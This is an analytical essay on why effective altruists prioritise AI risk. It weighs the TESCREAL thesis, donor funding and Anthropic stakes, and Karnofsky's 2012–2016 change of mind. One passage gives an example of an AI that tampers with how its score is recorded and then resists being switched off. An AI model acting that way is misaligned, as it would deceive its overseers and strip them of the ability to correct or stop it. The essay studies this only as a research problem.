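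Two responses by bloggers and forum users show how easily others can copy the method. Torres argues that the seven ideologies belong together partly because they are influential in AI. *Against TESCREALISM* replies that democratic politics are also influential there, but nobody adds them to the acronym. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a discussion on the movement's forum, includes a similar genealogy of the critics, from Catholic and royalist polemics against Calvinism, through Romantic reactionaries, to the environmental and anti-globalisation activism of the 1990s. Critics of AI companies would rightly object that this ancestry has no bearing on whether Kenyan data workers deserve better pay.

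Brennan goes too far in the other direction by claiming that Torres completely rejects technological progress. Torres did once call for slowing or halting innovation, and Brennan fairly asks what would then happen to premature babies on ventilators. But the 2024 paper recommends building narrower AI systems, and Torres told Hendrix that harsh criticism can help people get the benefits of a technology.

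### Why some want AI faster and others want it stopped

Andreessen for a time described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList". In 2023 he wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths and that preventing AI from saving lives was "a form of murder". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes this passage as an example of a longtermist obligation to build. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite halt the same year. The thesis places both men in the same bundle, so belonging to it cannot explain why they disagree about slowing AI down.

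In the Truthdig discussion, Torres said that accelerationists and "doomers" share a vision of the future and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everybody. Brennan similarly argues that Torres's own disagreement with longtermists over climate change is mainly about probabilities. Ord put the chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in a thousand, and the chance for AI at about one in ten. Anyone who accepts both estimates has a strong reason to worry more about AI, whatever their vision of the far future.

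The TESCREAL ideologies may explain why people in these circles were thinking about superintelligence in 2005, when hardly anyone else was, but not why some of them came to fear it. That depends on how hard they expect advanced AI to be to control, and they might have formed that expectation from arguments, temperament or friends. Brennan claims that philosophy has little to do with it, which is an exaggeration, since a person's values affect which dangers she bothers to estimate. But if Andreessen came to accept Yudkowsky's forecast, he could want AI development halted without changing his philosophy.

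Torres replies that even the most extreme doomers want AGI eventually, because they expect it to bring immortality and the settlement of space. They object only to building it before they are ready. Torres adds that their definition of humanity includes posthuman descendants. By that definition, preventing human extinction would not require our species to survive, provided that something suitable replaced it.

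This difference of values is real and would matter a great deal if safe superintelligence were available. It matters less while the question is whether to build a dangerous one, because a machine that kills eight billion people is a catastrophe under either definition. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, and is much closer to Yudkowsky on that question than Andreessen is, even though Torres and Yudkowsky have opposite hopes for the distant future.

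### Later uses of the thesis

Scholars have since used the thesis mostly to criticise technology companies and their leaders, and less to explain effective altruism. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) had already described it as one of the weapons in a dispute between researchers on AI ethics and researchers on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. Some on the ethics side went beyond explaining where alignment research came from and held that the influence of these ideologies makes it morally and intellectually illegitimate.

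The science journalist Adam Becker brought related criticism to a wider audience in *More Everything Forever* (2025). Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, describes an ideology of technological salvation that reduces every problem to a technical one, promises endless growth and offers an escape from death. He spends much of the book on whether the promised technologies, such as cities on Mars and minds in computers, are plausible. That gives his argument an advantage over criticism that only traces where the ideas came from, because physics or biology can settle some of it. It also means that his case against AI risk depends on what AI turns out to be able to do.

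*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, separates two effects of longtermism that the acronym tends to merge. Longtermism can lead people to criticise AI because of existential risk, or it can reinforce the push to build AGI by making it seem necessary for humanity's future. The paper mainly criticises the executives' belief that technology is better than every other way of solving problems. Few effective altruists who buy malaria nets or lobby for hen welfare could hold that belief consistently, because they rely on simple tools and political action.

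*Whose Safety?* (November 2026) applies the thesis to AI safety and race. It draws on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought presents one kind of person as the model for all humanity. The paper argues that the humanity AI safety promises to save leaves out Black and other marginalised people, and that fear of an apocalypse has spurred members of the bundle to try to build AGI first. The second claim fits the founders of several AI companies, but not those who campaign to stop everyone, including their own friends, from building it.

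Torres's position has changed little. In a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres says that the framework identifies the root causes of the race, whereas other critics study its consequences. Hughes and Sennesh have not changed their minds either. In Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), they discussed what is wrong with the acronym and what a futurism of the left might look like.

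### Members who stay with malaria or animals

Torres suggests that effective altruism leads naturally to longtermism. If so, its members should drift towards AI the longer they think, and many have. But in 2024 members still wanted to give slightly more to people in the near term than to longtermist causes, and almost a quarter of the money to animals. The members who favour these other causes read the same forums and know the same enormous estimates of how many people could live in the future.

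Brennan describes how effective altruists avoid the conclusion. They talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument past the point where it seems mad, even if they haven't found the faulty step. Some accept the danger from AI but deny that a larger population of worse-off people could be better than a smaller, happier one. Others work on preventing engineered pandemics and donate a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. They find it hard to say why they stopped where they did, and Brennan reports that the question makes everyone uncomfortable.

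They also have a more principled reason to divide their efforts. Brennan compares it to picking the low apples from many trees, because even the tree with the most fruit has branches that are hard to reach. A funder who thinks the far future matters most could run out of good AI projects before running out of money, and could then do more good by funding bed nets. This argument is about tractability and has little to do with anyone's vision of utopia.

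Concern for animals is even harder to fit into the bundle. Torres objects to a passage in which MacAskill suggests that destroying wild habitats might be good on balance, because fewer wild animals would suffer. According to *Against TESCREALISM*, however, Yudkowsky does not believe that animals are conscious. These two central figures in the bundle therefore disagree about whether animals can suffer, which determines whether a cage-free campaign is worth funding. A member who thinks hens can suffer has a reason to spend money on them now, but nothing in transhumanism or cosmism settles whether they can.

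## The claim that wealthy donors set the priority

Most of effective altruism's money has come from a handful of people who made fortunes in technology, and even members who keep working on malaria or hen welfare need someone to fund them. If that money explains the focus on AI risk, the average member's hopes for the far future matter very little. On this account, a few donors worried about AI and paid people to work on it, and the movement's jobs, conferences and opinions followed. Luke Kemp has made this case from inside the field, and since 2023 opponents of AI regulation have made it much more loudly.

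### The donors and the sums

Cremer and Kemp listed the field's main backers in a footnote to their 2021 paper. On 1 December 2021 they found that the AI grants in Open Philanthropy's public database totalled $196 million, compared with $99 million for preventing pandemics and $37 million for other global catastrophic risks. They noted that some of the AI grants were unrelated to existential risk. Five donors, counting Moskovitz and Tuna as one, stand out in the years before 2023.

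| Donor | Fortune from | Support for work on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype | Co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012; his Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million in 2025 |
| Elon Musk | PayPal, Tesla, SpaceX | $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Facebook | Grants through Open Philanthropy from 2015, $196 million by December 2021 |
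| Vitalik Buterin | Ethereum | Backed a $25 million AI safety programme at the Future of Life Institute in 2021 |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | FTX | The FTX Future Fund made 262 grants and investments, on AI and other subjects, by June 2022 |

Buterin made his largest gift, a 2021 donation to the Future of Life Institute, in a joke cryptocurrency. Politico reported in 2024 that the donation had brought the institute about $660 million, more than three times what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI by the end of 2021.

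The sums have since grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to its AI work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, nearly twice what Cremer and Kemp counted for all years up to 2021. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, which used the funder's public database, puts the 2025 total higher, at about $400 million, probably because it includes grants from a second fund.

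The bulletin's estimates for the main funders total roughly $550 million for 2025, with nearly three-quarters from Coefficient Giving. Its share should fall below 60% in 2026. The bulletin's forecast includes $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

The concentration of funding is the best reason to take this explanation seriously. For years, many people who wanted to work on AI risk had only one large funder to ask, whereas a malaria researcher turned down by one agency can usually apply to another.

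### How money can shift opinion without bribery

Suppose twenty graduates join the movement. Ten think AI is the most important problem, and ten would rather work on prison reform. A donor offers ten fellowships in AI safety, which go to the first group. Five years later, the fellows run organisations, speak at conferences and choose the reading for student groups, while most of the others have become lawyers or teachers who come to a meeting twice a year. A survey of the movement's leaders would now show that nearly all of them prioritise AI, even though none of the twenty has changed their mind.

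Coefficient Giving pays for most of the steps in such a career. It offers fellowships, scholarships, support for group organisers and money for people who want to change fields, and its programme on catastrophic risks has also paid for effective altruism's community work. Berger writes in the organisation's 2025 letter that its early AI money went mainly to talent pipelines and new research centres. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project at Stanford that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows. MATS now runs several groups a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field.

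Small grants can matter as much at the start of a career. EA Funds reports that its Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 until it closed in 2026, totaling just under $35 million. The average grant was a little over $40,000, and many recipients had never received a grant before.

Berger has confirmed that some of the field depends on donors. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Asked in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) whether organisations like Redwood would exist without philanthropy, Berger said they clearly would not.

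The same donors have also given heavily to global health, but dollar for dollar, those grants should have much less influence on effective altruists' opinions than grants for AI safety. A grant for malaria nets pays for the nets and for staff in Nigeria or Congo who don't fill in the movement's surveys. A grant for AI safety often pays the salaries of people who are already in the movement or soon will be.

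Donors can also discourage disagreement. Kemp told MIT Technology Review in 2022 that a few funders with "a very particular ideology" select for ideas they like, consciously or not, and that researchers have to use the funders' language to advance. This matches what reviewers had privately told him and Cremer about the risk of losing grants. However, he said this while working at a centre that Tallinn had co-founded.

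Some donors have paid for disagreement. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for critical perspectives on AI. FTX failed before the fund could award them, but Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest the next year, and both first prizes of $50,000 went to essays that gave reasons to worry less about AI. These contests address only part of Kemp's complaint, because they invited people to dispute the funders' estimates, and someone who rejected the practice of multiplying probabilities by enormous stakes had less chance of winning.

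### Friends and grants

Open Philanthropy published the clearest evidence of personal ties. In March 2017 it gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Its grant page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky went to work there in 2025.

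Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing this, and Berger for mentioning in his 2025 letter that his wife works at MATS. But disclosure does not remove the problem, because a grantmaker who lives with the people he funds can hear their arguments much more easily than those of sceptics, who have to ask for a meeting. Cremer and Kemp point out that many donors also hold advisory posts in the field, as Musk did at the Cambridge centre.

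But the 2017 disclosure does not fit well with the idea that donors imposed their view on researchers. Amodei and Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy, so the researchers influenced the funder at least as much as it influenced them.

### Whether the money came first

The movement's founders were convinced that existential risk was a priority before the large grants began. If donors had created the priority, the grants should have come first. Ord, Matheny and Shulman were writing about existential risk by 2007. In November 2012, MacAskill wrote on LessWrong that, for anyone who took the arguments seriously, existential risk "dwarfed" global poverty as a cause. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015.

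Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and a fierce critic of the movement, quotes MacAskill's remark in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* as evidence that effective altruists deceived their recruits. The dates she gives, like Gleiberman's, count against the claim that effective altruists got the idea from donors. She also quotes Jonas Vollmer, who said in 2018 that his fundraising organisation put the long-term future first but that it was "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". This counts against the claim too, since someone who chose causes by how easily they raised money would have stayed with poverty.

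The donors mostly learned about AI risk from people in or near the movement. Tallinn read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and arranged to meet him. Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, a few months before he gave the $10 million. In 2012 MacAskill persuaded Bankman-Fried, then a student mainly interested in animal welfare, to earn money and give it away.

Moskovitz and Tuna relied on researchers from the start. Tuna recalled in a conversation at Stanford PACS, a centre that studies philanthropy, that they set up a joint project with GiveWell instead of hiring staff for their own foundation, Good Ventures. That project became Open Philanthropy, which took up AI after Karnofsky changed his mind. Berger told Smith that he and his colleagues tried to be more philosophical than most foundations. He said they funded AI safety when it seemed weird, because a low probability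 of a very large effect justified the attention.

Although others persuaded the donors, the donors still influenced which causes grew. Rich technologists hear many appeals, and a cause that fails to interest them stays small. They can also overrule their advisers. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas that Open Philanthropy's staff had supported, including wild animal welfare and the possible sentience of digital minds, and organisations in those fields had to look for other donors. If Moskovitz and Tuna had done the same with AI safety in 2016, the field would probably be much smaller today, whatever the founders believed.

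Unlike the founders, most ordinary members who prioritize AI risk came to that view after 2015, when Musk and Open Philanthropy began funding work on it. The grants could have changed their minds, but so could progress in AI.

Two comparisons suggest that money was not the main influence. Members' ratings of animal welfare also rose after 2020, although that cause receives only about a tenth of the movement's funding. Leaders thought AI should get about the same share of resources in 2024 as in 2019, even though Open Philanthropy committed nearly as much to AI in 2024 alone as in all the years up to 2021. If more funding steadily strengthened leaders' belief in the cause, one would expect that share to have grown.

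### What happened after FTX collapsed

In November 2022 the movement lost one of its largest donors, Bankman-Fried, who had planned to give away up to $1 billion by the end of the year. When his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, ran out of money, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on long-term risks while it worked out what it could afford. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

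Members rated AI risk higher in 2024 than before the collapse, and the number of people working full-time on AI safety nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. If concern about AI had depended on his money, it should have weakened.

But other things changed at the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, which gave people a new reason to think about AI. Moskovitz and Tuna soon resumed giving. The Future Fund had existed for less than a year, so few people can have built a career on its grants. Some members also left in disgust, and if most of them had joined because of the movement's work on malaria, their departure would have raised the average concern about AI among those who stayed. So the collapse shows only that the movement could lose one large AI donor and still prioritize AI risk while another remained.

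### Shares in Anthropic

The early donors did not make their fortunes from AI, although Tallinn and Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014. Several donors later acquired stakes in Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, of $124 million, in May 2021 and sits on its board as an observer. Moskovitz invested too. FTX invested $500 million in 2022, and its bankruptcy administrators later sold the stake for over $1.3 billion. Many effective altruists work at Anthropic and own shares in it.

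Those shares became easier to sell and give away in autumn 2026, when Anthropic went public. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) mentions the offering and suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes now depend heavily on AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, had reported in September that the field's next wave of money depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the two offerings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give around $40 billion. The field received about $550 million in 2025, so even a small fraction of that $40 billion would greatly increase its funding.

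Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, though Berger denied that it was the "Anthropic Foundation".

Wealth from Anthropic shares cannot explain why effective altruists took up AI risk, because Anthropic did not exist until 2021, but it could affect what they recommend now. A donor whose endowment rises with Anthropic's share price has a reason to favour safety research, and rules that Anthropic can easily meet, over a halt to AI development. That incentive is more likely to lead the donor to play down the danger, or to trust Anthropic to handle it, than to invent it.

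Tallinn does not seem to have acted on that incentive. The funder bulletin lists speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches among his priorities, and most of these would reduce the value of AI companies if governments adopted them. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* grants that SaferAI's downgrades suggest its ratings are not simply friendly. But it argues that if an early investor in a drug company funded the institute evaluating its drug, the institute would have to disclose the conflict however critical its findings were. This demand for disclosure is fair whether or not AI is dangerous.

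In a post on X, Kevin Bass (2026) says that Good Ventures' Anthropic stock grew from $500 million in early 2025 to over $7.7 billion, though nobody has confirmed these figures. He argues that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and many other organisations depend on this money and therefore need Anthropic to survive. As the company grows, he argues, they can pay for louder warnings about AI, whether or not the facts support them.

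By that reasoning, malaria charities belong to the network too. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces a pledge that makes the income of the movement's best-known charity depend partly on the success of AI companies. Nobody infers from this that the foundation exaggerates malaria. Bass's argument is stronger for METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, because an evaluator should not depend on the financial success of the company it evaluates.

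Moskovitz and Tuna's latest commitments also make it hard to argue that they care mainly about AI. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 to 2028, including $2 billion for expanded work on malaria. The GiveWell commitment for 2026 was $1 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI that year.

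### The charge in politics

The donors became a political story in 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI advisers in Congress. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025), a position paper from the civil-society group AlgorithmWatch, cites one such case as direct influence. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. But Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so he was an obvious choice to lead that work with or without Katz.

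Loi and colleagues also argue that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies. They reason that profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. This overlooks the regulation that worried people ask for, which some AI companies evidently consider expensive, even if Anthropic does not. Molly White, who tracks the industry's political spending, found that a group with backing from OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent $6.3 million to defeat Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York who had sponsored a state law on catastrophic risks from AI. A group with Anthropic's backing had spent about $3.5 million to support him.

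Critics on the right say the donors have hurt the AI industry. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt's estimate that a few donors, Open Philanthropy by far the largest, had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. He cited as evidence a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

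Weiss-Blatt's total is plausible, but Sacks, like Kemp, has to show that people would have believed something else without the money. The Ipsos poll he cites suggests the opposite. Ipsos's 2022 figures were 78% and 35%, so Americans became slightly more favourable to AI during years of heavy spending by the donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

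Later versions of the charge use larger numbers. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about "AI doomerism", which cites a report from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group. According to the report, a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion. But Coefficient Giving had given away about $7 billion in total by September 2026, much of it for health and animals, so the $5.9 billion almost certainly includes a lot of spending unrelated to AI. The Post also quotes Nathan Leamer, whose organisation, Build American AI, belongs to the same pro-industry network that opposed Bores. Neither his funding nor Moskovitz's funding of AI safety researchers shows that the recipients are wrong.

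The complaint is more convincing when it concerns secrecy. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for coverage of AI, and readers of that coverage ought to know this. *The Influence Machine*, from the same newsletter as *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, examines Public First Action, the main political group on the safety side, whose only confirmed major funder is Anthropic. The group lists transparency as its top issue in AI policy, but at least $5.5 million it passed to election campaign committees came from donors it has not named.

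## The defenders' account, in which arguments changed minds

Moskovitz and Tuna's money went to AI safety largely because Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, changed his mind about it. Defenders of the movement say that most members who put AI first also changed their minds, after looking for flaws in the argument and finding none. Wiblin said this of his own circle in 2015. But people usually describe their old opinions from memory, which is biased toward what they believe now. Karnofsky published his objections in 2012 and his reasons for dropping them in 2016, so we can compare his later account with what he wrote before he was persuaded.

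### The critic of 2012

Karnofsky heard about AI risk from the rationalist community in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, and never thought it ridiculous. Writing for GiveWell (2010), he called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and said it was a shame that so many people laughed the subject off. But he didn't think donors should support the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. When Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) discussed the institute, Tallinn suggested research on tripwires that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky answered that this was a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use.

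In May 2012, Karnofsky explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, which hoped to work out a "Friendly" set of goals for a superintelligent machine. Karnofsky thought switching on such a machine would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because nobody could experiment first.

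Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores many routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent, by contrast, works out the best action and carries it out. Almost all existing software could run as a tool, and he saw no reason why advanced AI should be different. In any case, he expected technology to change so much that theories of friendliness written in 2012 would probably be irrelevant.

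Karnofsky's remaining complaints were about the institute itself. It had few achievements, and it had lost almost $119,000 to theft in a year when its budget was about $541,000. Above all, it had no impressive endorsements. He assumed that experts on the question existed and ignored the institute because they knew of strong counterarguments. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply, and said that better achievements or endorsements might also change his mind.

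His later reversal was therefore smaller than it sounds. In 2012 he already believed that an all-powerful agent would very likely be catastrophic and that preventing human extinction was a promising field for donors. He did not yet believe that anyone could do useful work on AI, or that he could discount the experts' silence as evidence against the concern.

### What changed his mind

Karnofsky described the change in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (September 2016). It began when he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. He gathered from them that most researchers in the field had no particular reason for dismissing AI risk and were either uninterested in it or afraid of looking unserious. In January 2014 his team began a "shallow investigation", a brief look at a field to decide whether to study it further.

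Karnofsky was able to test his expectations when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. He had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore the book or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem in giving machines the right goals. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and none of the critics who were researchers used his own argument about tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. Those colleagues could hardly have had an unpublished refutation of arguments they hadn't encountered.

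A conference organised by the Future of Life Institute in early 2015 settled the matter for him. The open letter that followed was vague, and he did not take it as an endorsement of Bostrom. But neither the letter nor the reports he heard from the conference contained the strong counterarguments he had been expecting for years.

Machine learning had also changed. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Karnofsky came to think that this method might make agents easier to build than tools, and that people might not be able to see how the resulting systems made decisions. Both possibilities weakened the case he had made in 2012.

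He concluded that no established field held the relevant expertise, because the problem combined technical and social questions and did not belong to any branch of computer science. As far as he knew, nobody had thought about it harder than Bostrom and the staff of the institute he had criticised. If there were no experts, the lack of expert endorsement was not evidence against the institute.

Even then Karnofsky hesitated, because the attention and Musk's $10 million might have made his help unnecessary. In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped fund the Future of Life Institute's research grants and hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field. In May 2016, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* announced that AI would get more senior staff time that year than any other cause. He had previously assumed that early research would not apply to future systems, but by 2016 he could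 list problems that people could already work on. For example, a system that learns to maximise its score might find a way to tamper with how the score is recorded, and then resist anyone who tries to switch it off.

New arguments played a surprisingly small part in Karnofsky's change of mind. By his own account, Bostrom's book mostly repeated what the institute had been telling him since 2007, and he changed his mind because of how other people reacted to it. This is a sensible way to learn about a subject one can't judge alone, but it made his conclusion depend on which people he heard from, and he heard much of that reaction through friends.

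### The sociologists' reading

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) interprets the same episode as a claim to authority. It combines three qualitative studies that the researchers began separately. The first, on neglected tropical diseases, drew on 55 interviews. The second, on cultured meat (grown from animal cells), drew on 76 interviews and years of observation. The third, which informs the section on AI, traced the history of transhumanism since the 1970s through archives and 46 interviews, held between 2016 and 2021, with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism. For the joint paper, the researchers did 5 more interviews on tropical diseases, 20 on cultured meat and 15 on AI safety.

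They found that effective altruists in all three areas trusted their own rankings over those of recognised specialists. Health campaigners had coined the term "neglected tropical diseases" to distinguish illnesses such as leprosy from malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, which got more money. Max Dalton, later the director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, still counted malaria as neglected because it was short of funds compared with other diseases. One interviewee said that "everybody is self-taught", and pointed out that hedge-fund employees had started GiveWell and philosophers had started Giving What We Can.

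Self-taught people could at least consult randomised trials of malaria nets. Nothing similar existed for AI, and staff at Open Philanthropy thought that surveys of experts and extrapolations from past progress were unreliable. Taillandier and colleagues say that the staff relied instead on "entrepreneurial intuition", the sense, familiar from venture capital, that a gifted investor can recognise an enormous opportunity before there is proof. On this reading, Karnofsky's conclusion that nobody was an expert was sincere but also convenient, because it left Open Philanthropy free to decide whom to trust and then build a field around them.

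Karnofsky gave some of the evidence for this himself. He wrote that philanthropy unavoidably depends on judgement calls, and compared his organisation to hedge funds and venture capital firms, where a change in how the leaders see the world can rightly change the investments. He had also become more willing to back long shots. When he and his colleagues looked into 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, he was surprised how many had happened without the quick, measurable feedback he used to insist on. He acknowledged that this made him more willing to fund work on AI.

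Taillandier and colleagues' reading explains less well why Karnofsky said no for so long, since he had the same access to intuition in 2012. They mention Bostrom's book and the open letter, but leave out Karnofsky's mistaken prediction about how researchers would receive the book, the developments in machine learning, and his efforts to find sceptics. They see the turn to AI as the outcome of a struggle inside the movement between people who prefer safe bets and people who prefer risky ones, and don't describe it as irrational.

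They report that Open Philanthropy gave $211 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley, between 2016 and 2023. This figure is too high. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) lists about $5.6 million to launch the centre. Open Philanthropy later renewed its support with about $12 million and added a supplement of $200,000. These grants total about $17.7 million, a twelfth of the sum in the paper, so the paper's total of more than $270 million for AI safety is also unreliable.

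### Evidence that would separate the two

If reasons changed Karnofsky's mind, we would expect him to have said beforehand what would change it, given something up, made forecasts that could turn out wrong, and dealt with his old objections. If he followed his intuition and his friends, we would expect him to have found his reasons after deciding, and the reasons to fit the decision suspiciously well.

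Karnofsky's earlier statements support the defenders' account. In 2012 he asked for endorsements from people with relevant expertise, and in 2014 Russell gave one, at least of the problem. In June 2014 Karnofsky wrote that he was trying to find out whether researchers were inactive because they were justifiably confident, and that he hoped to make AI a priority if not. He published his full case in May 2016, three months before the Berkeley grant and ten months before the $30 million for OpenAI.

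Karnofsky's consultation of sceptics is weaker evidence. By that May his team had asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation and talked to 25, about three-quarters of them senior. The team had tried especially hard to find critics, but met fewer strong sceptics than it expected. However, a few prominent researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk, and most of the others had spent little time on the question. The team was also by then asking for comments on plans it had already drawn up. Karnofsky wrote that these conversations made him only slightly more confident.

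He gave up little by changing his mind. He had to admit publicly that he had misjudged an important problem for years, and he committed staff time, which he considered scarcer than money. In return he drew closer to people he liked. He came to regard effective altruists as his organisation's natural peer group, and by then he had close personal ties to AI researchers. He listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations but judged that his changing social circle had been a minor influence, which is hard for anyone to judge about himself. However, Dario Amodei, Nick Beckstead and Cari Tuna had all commented on a draft of his 2012 critique. He therefore already knew some of the people who supposedly won him over, and he kept his earlier view for several more years.

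Karnofsky (2016) also forecast, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years. He meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, for instance by doing most of the jobs that people had in 2016. He was disagreeing with people such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had said that dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. No single outcome could prove Karnofsky's forecast wrong, but progress since then has fit his view much better than Ng's.

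In the same post, Karnofsky gave cultured meat at most a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. Other effective altruists were promoting cultured meat at the time, and Taillandier and colleagues report that talk of a "disruptive" business model, inspired by Silicon Valley, helped keep the project going. If enthusiasm for disruptive technology had guided Karnofsky, he would probably have been more hopeful about cultured meat.

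He dealt with his old objections unevenly.

| Karnofsky's objection in 2012 | His position by 2016 |
|---|---|
| A machine with "Friendly" goals would still be disastrous | Accidents with advanced AI are a real risk, though probably not a likely one |
| Advanced AI could be a tool rather than an agent | Agents may be easier to build, and machine-learning researchers did not use this argument |
| Work done now will be irrelevant | AI may arrive within 20 years, and some technical problems are already clear |
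| No experts endorse the institute | No field has the relevant experts |
| The institute is badly run | It has improved |

His reply about irrelevance is good, and so is the technical half of his reply about tools. The other half, that other researchers did not use the tool argument, matters less because an argument can be sound and unpopular. His reply about experts is the most worrying because he turned it into a rule. He resolved to hold a lack of expert support against an idea less often, and to give more weight to ideas popular among effective altruists. If everyone in the movement followed this rule, each member's confidence would depend partly on everyone else's.

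The defenders therefore better explain why Karnofsky stopped dismissing AI risk, but the sociologists better explain why he ranked it so high. He wrote that AI would probably have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes whatever the timing, but that he would not have given it such priority without his 20-year forecast. He based that forecast mainly on many undocumented conversations with three technical advisers, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he described as close friends and not a representative sample. He said he did not expect outsiders to find it highly convincing.

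### Other conversions and refusals

Alexander Berger and Dylan Matthews both came round after watching AI improve for years, which is roughly what the defenders' account predicts. A graduate student in computer science told Taillandier and colleagues that he changed his mind for a different reason. He had rejected the movement's arguments about AI safety because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning. He then thought more about population ethics, which includes the question of how much weight to give to people who may never exist. He decided that future people mattered more than he had thought, and took up AI safety as a career.

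An argument convinced this student that the stakes were high enough to outweigh his technical doubts about AI, though it doesn't seem to have convinced him that those doubts were mistaken. His case supports Cremer and Kemp's suspicion that unusual values help to make AI the top priority, but it also shows that a member can reach those values by reasoning.

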